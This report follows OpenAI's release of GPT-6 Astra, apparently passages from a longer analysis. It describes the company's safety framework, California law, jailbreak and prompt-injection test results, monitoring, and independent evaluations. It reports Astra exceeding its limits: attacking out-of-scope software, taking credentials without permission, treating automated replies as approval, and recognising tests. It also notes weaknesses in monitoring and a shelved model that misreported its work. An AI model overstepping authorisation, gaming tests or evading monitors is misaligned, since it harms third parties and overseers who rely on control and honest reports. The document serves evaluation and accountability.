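Two outside commentators viewed the August pause more favourably. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered it a legitimate effort, but said that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment would determine how long such efforts lasted. Both were assessing whether the pause was sensible, not whether it complied with the rule. Anthropic had withdrawn its own pledge to pause in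 February and argued in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, whereas OpenAI still had a published rule that critics could judge it against.

That rule may change. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a revision meant to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The company planned to involve outside organisations and gave no date.

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, so a revision was not suspicious in itself. It appears not to have made the update in time, because it still quoted the version 2 definition when it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September. A new version could name a Critical standard and require an outside check, but it could also remove the requirement to halt development, which nothing in version 2 prevents.

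### California law

California has made some of these promises legally binding. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and the Midas Project based its February complaint on it. As Nolan summarises the law, major AI companies must publish and follow safety frameworks and must not make misleading statements about their compliance. Penalties can run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

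The halting rule probably falls outside this duty. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under the California law. The document is also the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for AI. It defines its highest cybersecurity tier in almost the same way as Critical, but does not require OpenAI to halt development at that tier. The company may approve further development and internal use if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The document also applies mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases.

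OpenAI's legal document gives only weak support for treating the halting rule as legally binding. In it, OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes release decisions. The ban on misleading statements might be more relevant if OpenAI had claimed to have followed the rule and its internal records showed otherwise. OpenAI made no such claim in its three statements between 7 August and 1 September, and did not mention the rule in any of them.

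## Whether the safeguards were strong enough for release

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may release a Critical model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework sets no numerical threshold for this, so applying the standard requires judgement. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards met the standard. The Safety Advisory Group and company leaders drew on an internal report about the safeguards. The system card summarises that report but leaves out details that might help attackers.

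OpenAI set out to cover two dangers. A malicious user could get Astra to develop exploits or attack a hardened target, or Astra itself could do harm that nobody authorised. The company's worst cases include a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

### Protection against malicious users

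As a first layer of protection, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse prohibited cyber requests and to avoid risky actions when it works as an agent. Classifiers, which are separate automated systems, then check for harmful content. Some read patterns in Astra's internal activity as it writes and pause a suspicious answer until a second check clears or blocks it. Others sort messages by topic and pass anything sensitive to a more capable model, which blocks high-risk answers.

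Other restrictions depend on the user. OpenAI reviews accounts that set off enough alarms, and can limit, suspend or ban them. For accounts it considers higher risk, it switches Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most work with both defensive and offensive uses. It also blocks anyone outside its trusted access programme from searching for flaws on a large scale or chaining several exploits.

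The most prominent figure in OpenAI's case concerns only the first layer. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of those about cybersecurity, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra, 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol) are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

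The choice of prompts probably explains some of it. OpenAI had other AI models write prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to do badly. But it took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

The test shows that Astra is harder to trick than Sol with attacks of this kind. It can't measure how often real attackers would succeed, because they choose their own prompts and can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once more than 80% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why a 91.5% refusal rate would not be enough by itself. However, one bad answer is rarely a complete attack,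 and customers face more obstacles than the test included, because OpenAI ran it without its classifiers.

OpenAI also tested the model and its safeguards together, which is more informative. Known cyber jailbreaks did not produce successful exploits on ExploitBench. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it introduced mitigations for them. Four private red-teaming organisations, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, also looked for jailbreaks. They could see which safeguard layer had blocked them and adapt, but found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

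Even so, OpenAI concedes that any model of this type probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests. It also reports that, in offline tests, the model that decides which answers to block performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, so the improvement since then seems to come from other safeguards.

An attacker can also target someone else's copy of Astra by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against such attacks, tried 1,810 of them on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

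Together, these results gave OpenAI good reason to expect that casual misuse would fail. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a patient, well-funded attacker, who is more likely to cause harm that counts as severe under the framework.

### The cost to defenders

Much defensive work resembles an attack, so the same restrictions hinder it. Before deciding how urgently to fix a flaw, a security team may need a proof of concept, a basic exploit that shows whether an attacker could use the flaw. In OpenAI's tests, the default version of Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks. With Daybreak Blue, the less restricted route for approved defenders, it completed 92%. For authorised practice attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The default version of Sol did slightly better than Astra's default version, completing 5% of the proof-of-concept tasks and 8% of the practice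 attacks.

The safeguards restrict even approved defenders. With Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI also warned on 1 September that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but it didn't estimate how often this would happen.

The jump from 2.4% to 92% also shows how much depends on OpenAI's vetting, since anyone who took over an approved account would gain most of that extra capability. OpenAI plans for compromised accounts. It requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security and continues to monitor what they do.

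### Unauthorised acts by the model

OpenAI modelled one of its tests on the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark its models had been attempting during the incident, and added honeypots, which were targets outside the assigned task that offered a shortcut to success. OpenAI reported that Sol pursued the honeypots in 56% of runs and Astra in none, and that Astra solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

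A much larger test used 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed, had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn, and used another AI model to simulate the tools. An automated monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or getting around security controls.

OpenAI published several other comparisons in the system card. Lower figures are better in every row.

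| Test | What counts as a failure | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Attacking a target outside the task | 0% | 55.4% |
| Blocked actions | Retrying or bypassing an action that a safety reviewer refused | 0% | 5% |
| Warnings | Working around an access restriction | 19% | 64% |
| Simulated workplace, default settings | Causing an unintended outcome, such as disclosing data | 3.0% | 8.0% |
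| Simulated Codex tasks | Receiving a flag for serious misbehaviour | 0.063% | 0.135% |

These are large improvements, but some of Astra's remaining failures were serious. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's credentials without permission and used them to read messages. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

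On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to explain how the tests relate to Astra's training. It had built the tests involving blocked actions and warnings after training ended. It developed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident and did not create training tasks to match it. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other settings, so the honeypot test was meant to show whether that training carried over to an unfamiliar temptation.

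OpenAI also cautioned that a score of zero on the honeypot test doesn't mean Astra would respect every limit in real use, because the test covered only two planted services, in unusually difficult problems. The company advised readers to weigh the good results against the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring, and the signs that Astra often recognises when it is being tested.

In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left those cases out, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, found such awareness in 50.6% of samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment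 either way.

### The AI Security Institute's simulation

AISI, however, reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off.

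AISI gave the models difficult security challenges. Earlier attempts at these had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Neither of the older models asked for permission.

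OpenAI had already published some of AISI's findings in the system card. In that earlier round, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, so the higher figure in its September post may come from a changed set-up. In the later tests, AISI still saw occasional complete attacks after it had tightened the wording of the instructions.

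OpenAI's and AISI's test results seem to conflict on whether Astra behaves better than Sol. The missing classifiers can't explain this, because OpenAI also ran its honeypot test without active cyber safeguards. A more likely explanation is that the tests had different targets. OpenAI's honeypots were part of the testing equipment, and attacking them resembles the cheating that Astra's training penalised. AISI's targets were outside software projects on what looked like the open internet. A model might learn not to attack testing equipment and still attack third parties.

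The gap between Astra and Sol may also partly reflect a difference in ability. The 29.2% figure counts completed attacks, so a weaker model would score lower even if it were just as willing to attack.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it expects to be watched, or it may attack because it thinks nothing real is at stake. AISI considers this the main limitation of its findings. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in them. But AISI pointed out that, in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. A model that attacks only when it believes the target is fake could therefore still do real damage.

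Help Net Security's report includes no response from OpenAI. In the system card, where it printed AISI's earlier figures, OpenAI said that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall. The security company Socket criticized how OpenAI had presented this, noting in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out the independent findings.

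AISI found a realistic type of situation in which Astra's alignment often failed. OpenAI describes alignment as its main protection against unauthorised acts, with monitoring as an additional layer. AISI's result does not show that the released version of Astra would behave this way, since OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks. Alignment failures matter most for agents that work unattended. On 29 September, OpenAI updated the card to cover "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by Astra.

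### Monitoring after release

If Astra exceeds its instructions while working for a customer, OpenAI relies on a monitor, similar to the one it uses internally, that can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs alongside Astra and doesn't approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the task.

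Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's, according to OpenAI's own tests, and this worried some outside readers of the system card. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes several of OpenAI's claims as unjustified, including that Astra cannot conceal its reasoning inside unrelated text and that some of its apparently better behaviour is good news. The essay suggests this behaviour may instead be a warning sign.

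The problem affects some of the alignment results too. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning, so a model whose reasoning revealed less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The honeypot result is less affected because an attack is visible in the model's actions. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned.

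### From release to December 2026

In late September, OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. AISI had also found GPT-6 Astra weak at staying within scope. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to hold back a model over alignment, but without comparable scores for the two models, it is hard to tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse or OpenAI had raised its standard. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

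GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had first confirmed that capability in September, in its most advanced model. If InfoCity's report is correct, eleven weeks later the capability was also present in a model that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as suitable for everyday work.

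OpenAI added further filters for cyber requests to the new models. The company said it was still working to widen defenders' access by extending Daybreak to more verified specialists, according to the Romanian report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

On 1 December, AISI published a test whose results made all these safeguards more important. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier networks and no planted route of attack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours and a cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they devised new techniques to reach it.

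AISI's test provides some of the evidence about GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not provided in September for the second Critical condition, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets. The evidence is still incomplete because the network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some of the usual Windows protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

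AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter protections, with extra vetting for wider access. That is a fair point about what the public can do with the model, but the test did not measure how well those protections work, so it is not evidence for or against OpenAI's claim that they reduce the risk of misuse.

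Evidence from real attacks would help to show whether the safeguards were strong enough, but the coverage cited here does not link either of two prominent cases to Astra. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security does not identify the model. In late November, an attack using AI took down online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions the attack but does not connect it to Astra, and TRT Haber reported that the government had not yet said who was responsible.
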